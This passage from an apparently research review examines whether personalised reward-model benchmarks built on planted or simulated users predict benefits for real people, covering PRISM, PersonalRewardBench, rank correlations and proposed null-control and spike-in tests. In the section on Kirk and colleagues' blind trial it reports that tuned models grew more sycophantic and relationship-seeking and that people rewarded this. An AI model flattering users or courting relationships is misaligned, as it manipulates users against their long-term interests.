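Another of its tests is more relevant to personas built from profiles. With a user's own history, one model's predictions scored 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. With only the user's profile and the current situation, the score fell to 0.52. The profile barely helped the model predict what that person would do, so a model that plays someone from a short profile has to fill in the rest from its general idea of such people.

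PERSONA, however, provides some evidence against the simplest kind of stereotyping, in which one characteristic dominates a persona's choices. For each characteristic, Castricato and colleagues built 40 personas with three other attributes, added the characteristic, and measured how much each persona's choices changed. No single characteristic overpowered the rest.

Their check with 80 people, described earlier, also found substantial agreement between GPT-4 and humans who imitated the same personas. But this agreement can't rule out flattening. Four people imitated each persona, and the researchers used the majority answer of three of them, which removes most of the variation between individuals before the comparison with GPT-4. The participants also worked from the same short profile as the model, so they may have relied on the same stereotypes. Real people who fit a profile could disagree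 with each other far more than people imitating it do.

Flattening can make a benchmark easier or harder, depending on whether it happens within groups or between them. If all the personas in a group make nearly the same choices, as in the rule-based datasets, a method needs only a few answers to assign a newcomer to a group. If personas from different groups become more like the same average person, as the simulated Kuaishou users did, the planted differences shrink, and a method may fail to find groups that would be easy to distinguish among real people.

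## Does success on planted groups predict success with real people?

If real people disagree less sharply than planted users and answer less consistently, personalising to them should help less. Researchers can check this by measuring predictive validity, which here means how well a method's scores on planted data forecast its scores with real people. Planted scores could predict which methods do best with real people, which would help a developer choose between methods. They could also predict how large a method's lead over a pooled model will be, which would help a developer decide whether to personalise at all. Only a few studies have tried these methods on real choices, and all of them have confounds.

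### Real choices on PersonalRewardBench

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) introduces PersonalRewardBench, built from the choices of 723 PRISM participants and 131 Arena visitors. Each method is given some of a test user's comparisons and predicts the rest. The table gives pairwise accuracies in per cent for methods built on Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. The AI judge is the same model, asked to pick the better response without information about the user.

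| Method | PRISM | Arena |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge | 52.8 | 53.7 |
| PAL | 54.2 | 56.7 |
| GPO | 56.5 | 56.7 |
| VPL | 58.2 | 54.9 |
| Pooled model | 64.3 | 68.3 |

VPL and PAL beat pooled models by 5 to 37 points on the planted tests. On data from real people, they trail pooled models by 6 and 10 points on PRISM, and by more on Arena. The 95% intervals on PRISM extend less than 2 points either way, so chance doesn't explain the gap there.

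But the pooled model had far more training data. It doesn't need a history for each user, so Ryan and colleagues trained it on the unfiltered datasets, with 43,532 comparisons from PRISM and 23,025 from Arena. They trained the personalised methods on the benchmark's own training users, 280 from PRISM and 23 from Arena. If comparisons were spread evenly over users, those groups supplied about 6,500 and 235 comparisons, which would give the pooled model about seven times as much data on PRISM and almost 100 times as much on Arena. With so little data, even a perfect method of personalisation would probably have lost on Arena.

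The choice of test items also matters. For PersonalRewardBench, Ryan and colleagues kept prompts that GPT-4o-mini rated as suitable for personalisation and response pairs on which five AI judges strongly disagreed. This makes the test harder for a pooled model, which can no longer score by recognising plainly better answers. But AI judges also disagree when two responses are equally good, and a person's choice between those may be close to a coin flip. UF-P-2 also leaves out pairs on which its users agree, but all the remaining disagreement is known to come from their planted tastes, whereas nobody knows how much of the disagreement in PersonalRewardBench comes from real differences in taste.

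SynthesizeMe, the method that Ryan and colleagues propose, allows a fairer test. It uses a language model to guess why a user made their earlier choices, keeps the guesses that help predict the same user's other choices, and turns them into a written persona. The researchers trained the pooled model on the same preference comparisons with and without these personas. On PRISM, accuracy with personas fell from 64.3% to 63.1% for the 8-billion-parameter model and rose from 63.5% to 64.0% for a 70-billion-parameter one. Adding personas, with or without examples of the user's choices, helped slightly in three of six settings, and every gain was within the margin of error.

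Users' histories did help a model that had no training on these datasets. The 70-billion-parameter AI judge scored 54.4% on PRISM without them and 57.8% when it was given selected examples of the user's earlier choices. Some of that gain may reflect what PRISM participants like in general, which the pooled model had already learned.

### A newer method that beats the pooled model

In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on PRISM and found nearly the same pattern. The pooled model scored 63.3%, VPL 58.3%, GPO 57.3% and PAL 56.7%. Their own personalised model, P-GenRM, scored 65.3%. It writes a description of the user and a list of scoring criteria before it judges the responses, so part of its 2-point lead over the pooled model may come from reasoning about the responses rather than from information about the user. Averaging 24 such judgements raised its accuracy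 to 68.1%.

The clearest sign that personal information helps comes from o3, an OpenAI model that Zhang, Lin and colleagues did not train. Its accuracy on PRISM rose from 56.3% to 63.9% when it worked through the same steps with information about the user. In a smaller test on 15% of the data, o3 scored 62.4% with a simple prompt and 66.2% when it also inferred a persona and saw what the user had said they wanted from a chatbot. Real users' choices therefore seem to reflect personal preferences that a method can learn.

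There is less evidence that real users form useful groups. Zhang, Lin and colleagues sorted users into 50 clusters by their inferred preferences, so that P-GenRM could borrow preferences from similar users. Sixteen judgements based on the user alone gave 66.7% accuracy on PRISM. Replacing half of them with judgements based on similar users gave 67.4%, a difference smaller than the standard error of either figure. With judgements based only on eight similar users, accuracy fell to 57.7%. The grouping may not explain all of that drop, because P-GenRM infers preferences for a particular conversation, and borrowed preferences may suit the new prompt badly.

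### PAL near chance, on choices nobody made

PAL appears to fail completely on a benchmark with a confusingly similar name. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies of 48.8%, 49.3% and 51.5% for PAL in three subject areas, where guessing would give 50%.

These scores don't measure how well PAL predicts real choices, because the data is semi-synthetic. Ma and colleagues started from 2,830 questions by real users, each with a list of things the user wanted the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed the list and another that deliberately avoided it, and the dataset records the first as the user's choice.

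Ma and colleagues also modified PAL. Each user appears in only one comparison, too little history to fit that user's weights, so they used a network to predict the weights from text about the user. They trained the system on Arena data. For the three scores above, they also withheld the users' profiles. With profiles, the same model scored 52.0%, 56.7% and 57.3%. Without profiles but with a smaller underlying language model, it scored between 57% and 62%. Scores that vary this much with the implementation are weak evidence about whether PAL's prototypes suit real people.

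Reward models can also score well on the benchmark without any information about the user, choosing correctly up to 76% of the time. Human raters gave the rejected answers 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 for helpfulness, and the chosen ones at least 4.9. Ma and colleagues explain that individual users' preferences overlap with what people want in general. A classifier given only how often each answer used common words such as "the" and "of" was right 61% to 65% of the time, well above PAL's near-chance scores.

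### PAL on real image preferences

Chen and colleagues tested PAL on real people's choices between AI-generated images, using the Pick-a-Pic dataset. They compared it with PickScore, an earlier reward model. Both models had learned from the dataset's first version, and Chen and colleagues noticed that about 58% of the test pairs in the second version had already appeared in the first version's training or validation data. On the 7,804 pairs without this overlap, PAL predicted 70.0% of choices correctly, compared with 68.0% for PickScore. PAL trained only about 6 million parameters on top of a frozen image model, while PickScore has almost a billion.

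PAL had only one prototype in this test (K = 1), so the result shows only that it works as an efficient pooled model. Chen and colleagues blame strict rubrics for making labellers' choices too uniform. They add that some projects monitor labellers' performance, and that a small share of users often supplies much of the data.

That explanation is plausible, and it could also account for weak results on other human datasets. But it needs testing, because it could be used to excuse any personalised method that shows no gain on real data. Researchers could run PAL on the same images with two or more prototypes. A clear gain would show that people's choices weren't uniform. If there were no gain, the choices could be uniform or PAL could have missed the differences.

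### Do the rankings carry over?

Xu and colleagues ran eight methods on planted and real users, which allows a direct estimate of predictive validity. The table gives each method's pairwise accuracy, in per cent, for users who were not in the training data. The personalised methods received between 9 (PersonalLLM) and 50 (TL;DR) comparisons from each of these users.

The HelpSteer2 users are the semi-synthetic ones mentioned earlier, who differ in how they weight human ratings of real responses. The TL;DR labels are the original human ones. MRM learns a starting point that a few updates can adapt to each user. PerSPL, Xu and colleagues' own method, also predicts how each user would judge a large pool of unlabelled responses and trains on its more confident predictions. The off-the-shelf model is a reward model trained on other data.

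| Method | PersonalLLM (planted) | HelpSteer2 (planted) | TL;DR (real) | Arena (real) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PerSPL | 95.5 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 81.0 |
| LoRe | 94.0 | 70.1 | 68.4 | 78.4 |
| MRM | 92.0 | 70.9 | 69.8 | 77.2 |
| VPL | 89.8 | 59.6 | 56.9 | 61.9 |
| GPO | 89.6 | 66.4 | 64.6 | 77.7 |
| Pooled model | 89.0 | 63.2 | 64.3 | 78.1 |
| PAL | 85.2 | 56.9 | 56.4 | 58.4 |
| Off-the-shelf model | 82.4 | 67.4 | 64.6 | 76.9 |

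The methods appear in order of their PersonalLLM scores. On Arena, the same methods rank 1st, 2nd, 5th, 7th, 4th, 3rd, 8th and 6th. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two such orders agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of methods and d is the difference between a method's two ranks. The squared differences add up to 28, so ρ = 1 − 168/504 = 0.67. With only eight methods, the 95% interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.93, so the true relationship could be anything from nonexistent to very strong. If the observed correlation stayed at 0.67, we would need about 29 methods to show that the true correlation exceeds 0.4.

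The estimate also depends on which methods we include. PerSPL comes first in every column, but its designers chose its settings separately for each benchmark, and developers tend to get better results from their own methods than from others'. Without PerSPL, the correlation falls to 0.50.

VPL and PAL have the opposite problem. Xu and colleagues ran them with the small language models in their released code, GPT-2 and OPT-350M, while all the other methods used text representations from an 8-billion-parameter reward model. On Arena, they also calculated accuracy for VPL and PAL over all comparisons together, but averaged the other methods' accuracies over users. The weak language model could easily explain why VPL is slightly ahead of the pooled model on PersonalLLM but 16 points behind it on Arena. Without VPL and PAL, the correlation rises to 0.77, but with only six methods the interval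 is even wider.

The two real datasets, TL;DR and Arena, have a correlation of 0.74, only slightly higher than the 0.67 between PersonalLLM and Arena. HelpSteer2 has a correlation of 0.71 with Arena and 0.99 with TL;DR, though the correlation with TL;DR fell to 0.90 when Xu and colleagues gave the methods 150 comparisons from each TL;DR training user instead of 100. In these data, planted users predicted the order of methods on a human dataset about as well as another group of real users did, and sometimes better.

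Dong and colleagues' results are less favourable. The same calculation on the eight accuracies they published for each dataset gives correlations with TL;DR of 0.59 for P-Soups and 0.37 for PersonalLLM. Their TL;DR data came from only five annotators.

Any of these correlations could be high for reasons unrelated to personalisation. A method with a better language model, or one that learns more efficiently from few comparisons, will tend to rank higher on every dataset, including those where users barely differ. The correlations therefore show whether methods that rank well on planted groups also rank well with real people, but not whether the ability to find planted differences carries over to real ones.

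Ma and colleagues tested another kind of predictive validity, whether reward models that score well on a benchmark also lead to better chatbot answers. They used six off-the-shelf reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from a small chatbot, and then to train it. A larger language model judged the answers against each user's list of wants. The rank correlation between Personalized RewardBench scores and the judge's ratings was 0.26 for picking answers and 0.37 for training, while the correlations for both parts of PersonalRewardBench were between 0.03 and 0.14. But with six models, the interval around 0.37 runs from about −0.6 to 0.9. The ratings were also an AI's opinion, based on the same lists that had produced Personalized RewardBench's labels, which gave that benchmark an advantage.

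### Do the gains carry over?

In Xu and colleagues' results, the size of a method's lead was much less predictable than its rank. LoRe led the pooled model by 5.0 points on PersonalLLM but only 0.3 on Arena. MRM led by 3 points on PersonalLLM but scored slightly below the pooled model on Arena. From the Arena results alone, we might conclude that gains on planted groups vanish with real people.

The results on TL;DR, where the users were real, contradict that conclusion. LoRe led by 4.1 points and MRM by 5.5. With 150 comparisons from each training user, LoRe's lead was 2.5 points.

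Neither real dataset gives precise enough results to settle the question. Only 38 Arena users had made enough comparisons to be included. Each run treated 19 of them as new users and tested on roughly 285 of their comparisons, so LoRe's 0.3-point lead amounts to about one comparison.

The pooled model is a weak baseline on TL;DR. After training on 2,000 TL;DR comparisons, it did no better than the off-the-shelf model, which had not been trained on the dataset. LoRe's 4-point gain could therefore come from learning the annotators' shared preferences more efficiently rather than from personalisation. Running LoRe with a single reward function for everyone would separate the two effects, as the run with one prototype did for PAL on planted data.

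### Asking the people themselves

Predicting people's recorded choices is only a step towards giving them responses they prefer. Kirk and colleagues ran the fullest test of whether personalisation produces such responses. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the original PRISM data, once with ordinary DPO and once with its personalised version, P-DPO.

The 530 returning PRISM participants compared these two models with an untuned Llama and a Llama whose prompt contained a description of the participant. They didn't know which model was which. In each of four rounds, a participant typed a message, saw all four responses and picked a favourite. They then talked to all the models for at least two minutes, ranked and rated them, and stated the most they would pay per week for each one.

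| Model | Share of first choices | Rating compared with untuned model (0–100 scale) | Weekly price compared with untuned model | Length of first response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 | 355 characters |
| Pooled tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 | 355 characters |
| Untuned | 22.0% | – | – | 306 characters |
| Description in prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 | 262 characters |

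Tuning on human preferences clearly helped, but personalising the tuning made little difference. Kirk and colleagues estimated a log-odds difference of 0.113 between the two tuned models, which means participants would pick the personalised model's first response about 53% of the time in a direct comparison. The 95% interval runs from just above 50% to about 56%.

This advantage was not quite significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.054). Once participants had talked to the models, the two did not differ significantly in how often they came first. The personalised model's ratings were 1.5 points higher, a small but significant difference.

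The tuned models may have beaten the untuned model partly because they wrote longer responses. Each additional 100 characters multiplied a response's odds of being the favourite by 1.57. Adjusting for length considerably reduced the tuned models' advantage, although the personalised model's remained significant. Length is less likely to explain the gap between the two tuned models, because their first responses were about equally long.

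The tuned models also scored about half a point higher on ten-point scales for sycophancy and for seeking a relationship with the user. People rewarded both traits in their ratings. Kirk and colleagues warn that these traits could harm users in the long run, so even a clear win in this experiment would not show that a model is good for people.

P-DPO's result on planted groups was very different: it scored 91% on the relabelled TL;DR data, against 59% for ordinary DPO. The experiment with people used the same two training methods, so this is the most direct comparison between planted groups and real people available for any of these methods. However, accuracy and shares of first choices aren't on the same scale.

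Several explanations fit the small gain. Participants may want similar things from a chatbot. The pooled model may have learned some individual tastes indirectly, because people who ask about certain topics tend to like certain kinds of answer. The original PRISM responses may also have been too similar to reveal differences in participants' values. Changing tastes are a less likely explanation, since 92% of participants agreed that their stated preferences from 2023 still held.

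The experiment covers one method, one fairly small language model, and about a third of the original PRISM participants. The poor result for the prompted model is even less general, because Kirk and colleagues used simple prompts with open models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, and they expect prompting to work better with stronger models.

### Can role-played users stand in for real ones?

Kirk and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on their profile from the original study. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's real conversations and ranked the four models. In the other, it held its own conversations before ranking the models.

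They measured agreement on individual rankings with Kendall's τ. Four models form six pairs. To calculate τ, they took the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, subtracted the number put in opposite orders, and divided the result by six. Random rankings average 0 and identical ones score 1. To see how consistent people were, they compared each participant's ranking with the order implied by that person's ratings in the same round.

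| | People's own consistency | GPT-4o judging real conversations | GPT-4o holding its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people's overall model scores | – | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Kendall's τ for individual rankings | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Same favourite model (25% by chance) | 69% | 40% | 32% |

GPT-4o reproduced the overall result almost perfectly but was poor at predicting individuals. A τ of 0.11 means it put about 55% of pairs in the same order as the participant did, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants' own rankings and ratings agreed on about 78% of pairs. That figure may overstate their consistency, since they gave both in the same sitting, but GPT-4o is far below it.

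Both results can be true partly because some biases cancel out in the totals. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the first model on its list top 45% of the time and the last one only 7% of the time. Kirk and colleagues had randomised the order, so each model benefited about equally over nearly 2,000 rounds, but the bias could easily decide the ranking in any single round. Real participants showed only a slight preference for the last position.

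The overall correlations are also weaker evidence than they look, because there were only four models and the large gaps between the tuned and untuned ones make a high correlation easy to achieve. The comparison that matters for pluralistic alignment, between personalised and pooled tuning, was also the closest. GPT-4o wrongly rated the personalised model slightly below the pooled one when it judged the real conversations, but it ranked the two correctly when it held its own conversations.

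Role-played users are related to planted groups but differ in one respect. A planted user's choices are correct by definition, whereas GPT-4o was trying to predict a particular person's choices and could be wrong. The two overlap in benchmarks such as PERSONA, where a language model plays the users and the designers treat its choices as correct. Kirk and colleagues' results show that role-played choices can be a poor match for the individuals they are supposed to represent, but not how well a method that recovers planted groups will do with real groups.

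GPT-4o was also an old model by the time the study appeared, and Kirk and colleagues point to more advanced ways of simulating users. Better simulators might predict individuals more accurately.

### When synthetic users help real ones

The most favourable evidence comes from research that uses synthetic users for training as well as testing. *FSPO* (2025) trains a language model on the preferences of many synthetic users so that it can adapt to a new person from a few of their choices. In its human study, 50 people labelled pairs of responses as examples of their tastes, then compared a response personalised to them with a baseline response on 11 other questions. Ryan and colleagues describe the results as showing that training on synthetic data helps a model generalise to real users. *FSPO* also reports benefits on PRISM.

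This is real transfer, because the model had to adapt to people who weren't part of the synthetic data. Shenfeld and colleagues also succeeded with volunteers using reward functions learned from simulated users. Invented preferences can evidently teach a model differences that matter to real people, such as how much detail an answer should give or how much expertise it should assume.

But useful training data isn't necessarily a good test. A model can learn from synthetic users how to adapt to people even if its score on those users greatly exaggerates the benefit. Beating a generic response also doesn't prove that the model matched the individual, because training may have improved its responses for everyone. Researchers could check this by giving each participant some responses personalised to somebody else. If people liked those just as much, the improvement would have little to do with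 their own tastes.

On the available evidence, a high planted score is a reasonable basis for trying a method on real users, but it poorly predicts how much they will benefit. The ranking of methods carried over moderately well in Xu and colleagues' data, though there were too few methods to be sure. The gain ranged from almost nothing on Arena to several points on TL;DR. P-DPO, the only method here with both a planted score and a large blind trial, led by 32 points in accuracy on planted data but received about 53% of first choices from real people.

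## What would a stronger evaluation look like?

P-DPO's results on planted data and with real people come from separate studies. A stronger evaluation would put each method through a planned sequence of tests, starting with the cheapest. Each test would check a different explanation for a good score, and a method that failed early would not go on to the more expensive tests.

Researchers have published versions of several of these tests, some in neighbouring fields. The sequence, the sample sizes, the four wrong-model generators, the label-switching design and the predictive-validity study below are proposals.

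| Test | What it rules out | What would count against a method | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null controls | Leaked answers, invented groups | A gain or groups that survive shuffling | Hours of computing |
| Graded planting | Success only on easy groups | Failure well above the detectability threshold, where another method succeeds | Days of computing |
| Wrong-model planting | Data that happen to suit the method | Falling below a pooled model when tastes take another form | A second team's time |
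| Injection into real data | Success only on tidy, artificial choices | Missing differences of a realistic size | Hours of computing |
| Real-user test | Gains that people don't notice | No lead over a matched pooled model or over responses adapted to somebody else | About $1,100 for participants |
| Predictive-validity study | Planted scores unrelated to real benefits | A weak correlation, which counts against the benchmark | About $8,400 for participants |

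### Null controls

The simplest null control replaces every pick with a coin flip. When Eldagla and colleagues did this and refitted their model, its accuracy fell to 50.6% on PRISM and 49.8% on Community Alignment, close to the 50% expected by chance. To catch leaks, researchers have to randomise the picks before processing the text. Randomising them afterwards would have hidden the bug in LoRe's code, because the punctuation that revealed the original picks would no longer have matched the randomised ones.

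Another control keeps the recorded choices but shuffles who made them. Researchers could randomly reassign comparisons among users, leaving each user with the same number as before. Users in the shuffled data would have no stable tastes, so a personalised method should do no better than a pooled one and should report a single group. Medical statisticians use similar controls. *Missing Data in Randomized Clinical Trials for Weight Loss*, for example, shuffled which patients counted as treated in 12 real datasets, which removed any treatment effect but kept the outliers and the pattern of dropouts.

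Repeating the shuffle shows how large a gain luck can produce. If the real gain is larger than every gain from 99 shuffled datasets, the probability of that happening by luck is 1%. One fit of Eldagla and colleagues' model takes about three minutes on an ordinary processor, so 99 fits would take about five hours. For methods that retrain a language model, 19 shuffles would be enough for a test at the 5% level.

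Comparing a method's clusters with random groups matters most when the gains are small. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) sorted 21 workers into two clusters and trained a reward model for each. The two models scored 53.2% and 52.7%, against 52.1% for a model trained on all the workers. Splitting the same workers at random many times, and training new models on each split, would show how often arbitrary groups do as well.

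Shuffling can mislead researchers who do it wrongly or interpret it alone. In *Is Personalized Modality Weighting Actually Personalized?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied video recommenders that weight images, sound and text differently for each user. They point out that swapping users' identities consistently before training changes nothing, because the model learns the same tastes under new names, so they swapped users' weights after training instead. On one dataset, this lowered one method's accuracy by 4.6 percentage points, which looks like strong personalisation. Yet the method was 0.7 points less accurate than a single set of weights for everyone.

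The swap was so damaging because the method computed its weights from the same user vector it used for its other predictions. When Zheng and colleagues gave the weights a separate vector, the loss from swapping fell to 0.02 points. A personalised method therefore has to beat a pooled model as well as its own shuffled version.

Replacing one user's history with another's also changes the topics in it. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a model that sorts news articles into categories, using six earlier articles from the same user.

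| History the model receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| Other users' articles, matched on category and similar in text | 78.4% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |
| None, after training with histories | 74.5% |
| None, after training without histories | 77.1% |

Replacing a user's history with a random one lowered the score by 10.1 points, but much of that drop came from the change of topic. A model given the history scored only 2.3 points higher than one that had learned to work without it. For users who were not in the training data, the score was 0.65 points higher with their own history than with a similar user's (95% interval −1.1 to 2.2).

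Results on other tasks are more encouraging. *PRIME* (2025) found that performance fell even when it replaced a user's history with that of the most similar user. In *APeB* (2026), a benchmark of shopping choices, users' own histories worked better than shuffled ones. A convincing control would swap in similar users' histories, test on new users, and retrain the baseline without histories.

Claims about who benefits also need a null control. In Romanova and colleagues' data, a tenth of users accounted for 51% of the total effect of swapping histories. Each user had only about five test items, and a simulation in which the effect was the same for everyone produced almost the same concentration.

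### Graded planting

A method that passes the null controls may still find only very obvious groups. Graded planting tests for this by starting with no signal and increasing it step by step. Zheng and colleagues planted preferences at four strengths and measured how well the learned weights revealed each user's planted preference, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score rose steadily from 0.57 to 0.89 in one dataset and from 0.64 to 1.00 in another. Their test could therefore detect personal preferences of these strengths, which makes its failure to find useful ones in the original data more informative.

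For preference data, researchers could vary how reliably users follow their group (five levels), how many comparisons divide the groups (two), how many answers each user gives (three) and how many people judge each comparison (three), which makes 90 settings. Fitting ten datasets per setting would take about 45 hours at three minutes per fit. The noise in users' answers has to be in the training data as well as in the test users' histories.

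Researchers could then plot each method's accuracy against signal strength, as a multiple of the detectability threshold. Because nobody knows how reliably real people follow their groups, a real dataset would appear as a range. The table applies the earlier formulas to two equal, opposed groups, with 4,096 text features where the method uses text. Groups are detectable when the value exceeds 1.

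| Dataset | 60% adherence | 70% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, with text | 0.08 | 1.2 | 6.2 | 48 |
| Arena, with text | 0.04 | 0.7 | 3.3 | 26 |
| Community Alignment, with text | 2.5 | 40 | 200 | 1,550 |
| Community Alignment, labels only | 0.09 | 1.4 | 7.0 | 54 |

Most planted benchmarks correspond to the last column, but real people probably belong further left. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the ten people who judged pairs again after three days favoured the same response 68% of the time. This would imply 80% adherence if one division into two equal groups explained all their stable tastes, but adherence to any one division would be lower if people also differed in other ways. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 75 repeats, and some mismatches may have been ties the second time.

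The most useful part of the plot is therefore between 60% and 80% adherence. A method that scores at chance where the signal is six times the threshold is missing groups that a better method could find. Any groups a method reports with confidence where the signal is a tenth of the threshold are probably spurious.

### Planting tastes that break the method's assumptions

Graded planting changes how strong the groups are but can leave their form unchanged. A method built around two groups should also face populations that aren't made up of two groups. Four generators would cover the most likely differences:

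- With continuous tastes, users' liking for long answers follows a bell curve with the same variance as in the two-group version. A method that finds groups may still predict well, but it shouldn't report two distinct types.
- With mixed membership, a user shares one group's taste in length and another group's taste in tone, so nobody fits a single group.
- With unequal groups, a minority makes up 5% of users. Ignoring them costs little overall accuracy, so researchers have to report each group's accuracy separately.
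- With preferences that depend on topic, half of users want short answers to factual questions and long answers to personal ones, and the other half want the reverse. If both kinds of question are equally common, everyone picks the long answer half the time overall. A method that gives each user one fixed weight for length would find no preference, although every user is perfectly consistent.

A team that didn't build the method should design the generator. The method's developers would hand over their code and settings first, and the other team would keep the planted tastes secret until it had the predictions. This prevents either side from adjusting the data or the method after seeing the results.

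The second team also has too much freedom, because it could find data on which any given method fails. It should therefore justify its choices with evidence about people, such as the single-peaked distribution of values in Zhang and colleagues' survey. It should also include one generator that fits the method's assumptions, so that readers can see how much accuracy falls when those assumptions fail. Some loss is normal, but the method has a serious problem if it is less accurate than the pooled model or reports precise group sizes in a population without groups.

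### Adding a known difference to real choices

Geneticists face a similar problem when they test methods for finding active genes. *Statistical Plasmode Simulations* (Schreck, Saadati and colleagues, 2023) describes one solution they use, the spike-in experiment. Researchers randomly divide real samples into two groups and add a known amount of genetic transcript to one. The samples are otherwise real, and a good method should find the added transcript.

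The resulting dataset is a plasmode, which means that it is built from real data and some of the truth about it is known. Researchers can also make plasmodes on a computer by resampling real people's characteristics and generating outcomes with a chosen effect. *Evaluating Statistical Methods Using Plasmode Data Sets* used real genomic data in this way to compare estimates of the false discovery rate, which is the share of apparent findings that are false.

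Eldagla and colleagues' injection of a signal into PRISM is the closest published equivalent for preferences, but the signal was very strong. Accuracy rose from 54% with no signal to 83% at the weakest strength they tried, and did not improve further when they made the signal eight times stronger. The weakest signal was half the median distance between two responses' embeddings, all along one direction out of 4,096. That is about 32 times the typical difference between two responses along a random direction. In the idealised calculation for text, groups became detectable at a few tenths of that typical difference.

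A more demanding test would keep most of the real picks and switch a few:

1. Take a dataset that records who made each pick, and choose a feature such as length.
2. Assign half of the users at random to a "long" group and the rest to a "short" group.
3. When someone in the short group picked the longer response, switch the pick with probability s. Do the opposite for the long group.
4. Leave all other picks alone, run the method and estimate how much the groups differ.

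If people originally pick the longer response 60% of the time and s is 0.2, the long group ends up picking it 68% of the time and the short group 48%. The gap equals s (here, 20 percentage points) whatever the original preference for length, apart from chance differences between the groups. Only about 10% of the labels change, so people's other tastes and most of their inconsistency remain in the data.

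Researchers could plant gaps from 5 to 30 points and report the smallest one that the method finds in 80% of runs. The lower end is realistic, since the difference between men's and women's toxicity ratings described earlier was about 5 points. Knowing this limit would also make negative results more useful. If a method reliably finds 10-point gaps in length preference but finds none in the original data, the data probably doesn't contain two equal-sized groups with a larger gap.

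Schreck and colleagues point out that plasmodes depend on having a representative sample and can't cover the rare or extreme situations that a fully artificial simulation can. Responses that barely differ in the values they express, as in PRISM, also leave little room to inject a difference in values. The real data may contain groups besides the planted ones, and researchers shouldn't penalise a method for finding those too.

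### A fair test with real people

Kirk and colleagues' experiment already meets the most important requirement of a fair test, because its personalised and pooled models learned from the same data and started from the same language model. The results would be easier to interpret if participants also judged some comparisons twice and saw some responses adapted to somebody else with similar interests.

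One possible design has 100 participants. In the first session, each judges 20 comparisons, which become their history. A week later, they repeat ten of those and judge 16 new pairs without knowing where the responses came from. Each new pair includes a response adapted to the participant. The other response comes from the pooled model in eight pairs and is adapted to the similar person in the other eight. At a minute per comparison and the $14 an hour paid in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants would cost about $1,100 before recruitment fees.

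This gives 800 choices for each contrast, enough for about an 80% chance of distinguishing a true preference of 55% from 50%. Detecting 53%, roughly the advantage Kirk and colleagues estimated, would take about 2,200 choices. They collected about 2,000 first choices, which helps explain why their result was borderline significant. These figures treat choices as independent, but choices by the same person tend to be alike, so the number needed would be somewhat higher.

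The 1,000 repeated comparisons would estimate people's consistency to within about 3 points, compared with about 11 for the 75 repeats in the memory study, but they can't show much about any single comparison. Saravanan and colleagues prove that about 15,000 repeated pairs, four times as many single votes, and some votes with a "no difference" button are enough to decide, with 95% confidence, whether one comparison calls for personalisation when the values are at least 0.1 from the cut-offs. This is a worst-case guarantee, so fewer might be enough in practice, but even a few hundred repeats per comparison would be impractical. Researchers should therefore average over many comparisons.

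*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends repeating items across sessions, rewording some of them and randomising their order. Choices that change with the wording or order are poor evidence of a stable taste. Inconsistency can also affect conclusions about the whole population. In the same paper, removing the most inconsistent annotators from a dataset changed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

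An AI judge would be cheaper but may miss what people like. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four language models predicted whether real users were satisfied with parts of personalised research reports, and none did significantly better than always guessing the more common answer.

### Share of room closed

A gain of 2 points could be most of what personalisation can achieve or only a small part of it. Researchers can show which by reporting the share of room closed:

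(personalised − pooled) / (ceiling − pooled)

The ceiling is the best accuracy that people's own consistency allows. Suppose a pooled model scores 64%, a personalised model 66%, and the ceiling is 74%. The personalised model gains 2 of the 10 points between the pooled model and the ceiling, or 20%.

Economists use the same idea to judge theories. In *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) divide a theory's reduction in prediction error by the largest possible reduction. By this measure, a leading theory of how people value gambles was 95% complete, while the best of the models they used for how people perceive randomness was 24% complete.

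The measure can rank results in the opposite order from raw gains. On UF-P-2, VPL gained 25 points, which closed half of the gap to the 100% ceiling. On the full version of Pets, it gained only 5 points, but that closed the whole gap to the same ceiling.

With real people, the ceiling is uncertain. If participants repeat 68% of their choices, it could be between 68% and 80%, as explained earlier. With a pooled score of 64% and a personalised score of 66%, personalisation would then close between 12.5% and 50% of the gap between the pooled score and the ceiling. Researchers should report this range along with the gain in points. When the gap is small, even slight errors in the scores can change the share closed a lot.

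Fudenberg and colleagues also warn that completeness changes with the dataset and the information available to the model. The same method can have very different completeness on a benchmark full of easy comparisons and on one full of near-ties. Completeness is also only as informative as the pooled baseline used to calculate it.

A very flexible model could achieve much of the possible improvement because it can fit almost anything. *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes a companion measure, restrictiveness, based on how closely a model can fit synthetic datasets drawn from a specified range. A good theory should fit real behaviour well and most of the synthetic behaviour badly. For personalised reward models, running the method on shuffled users serves a similar purpose.

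### Do planted scores predict real ones?

These tests evaluate one method at a time. Finding out whether a planted benchmark predicts real benefits requires many methods, each scored on both planted and real data. Across the eight methods compared earlier, the rank correlation between PersonalLLM and Arena scores was 0.67. The table shows how the approximate 95% interval around that value would narrow with more methods.

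| Number of methods | 95% interval around 0.67 |
|---|---|
| 8 | −0.07 to 0.93 |
| 12 | 0.16 to 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.32 to 0.86 |
| 30 | 0.41 to 0.83 |

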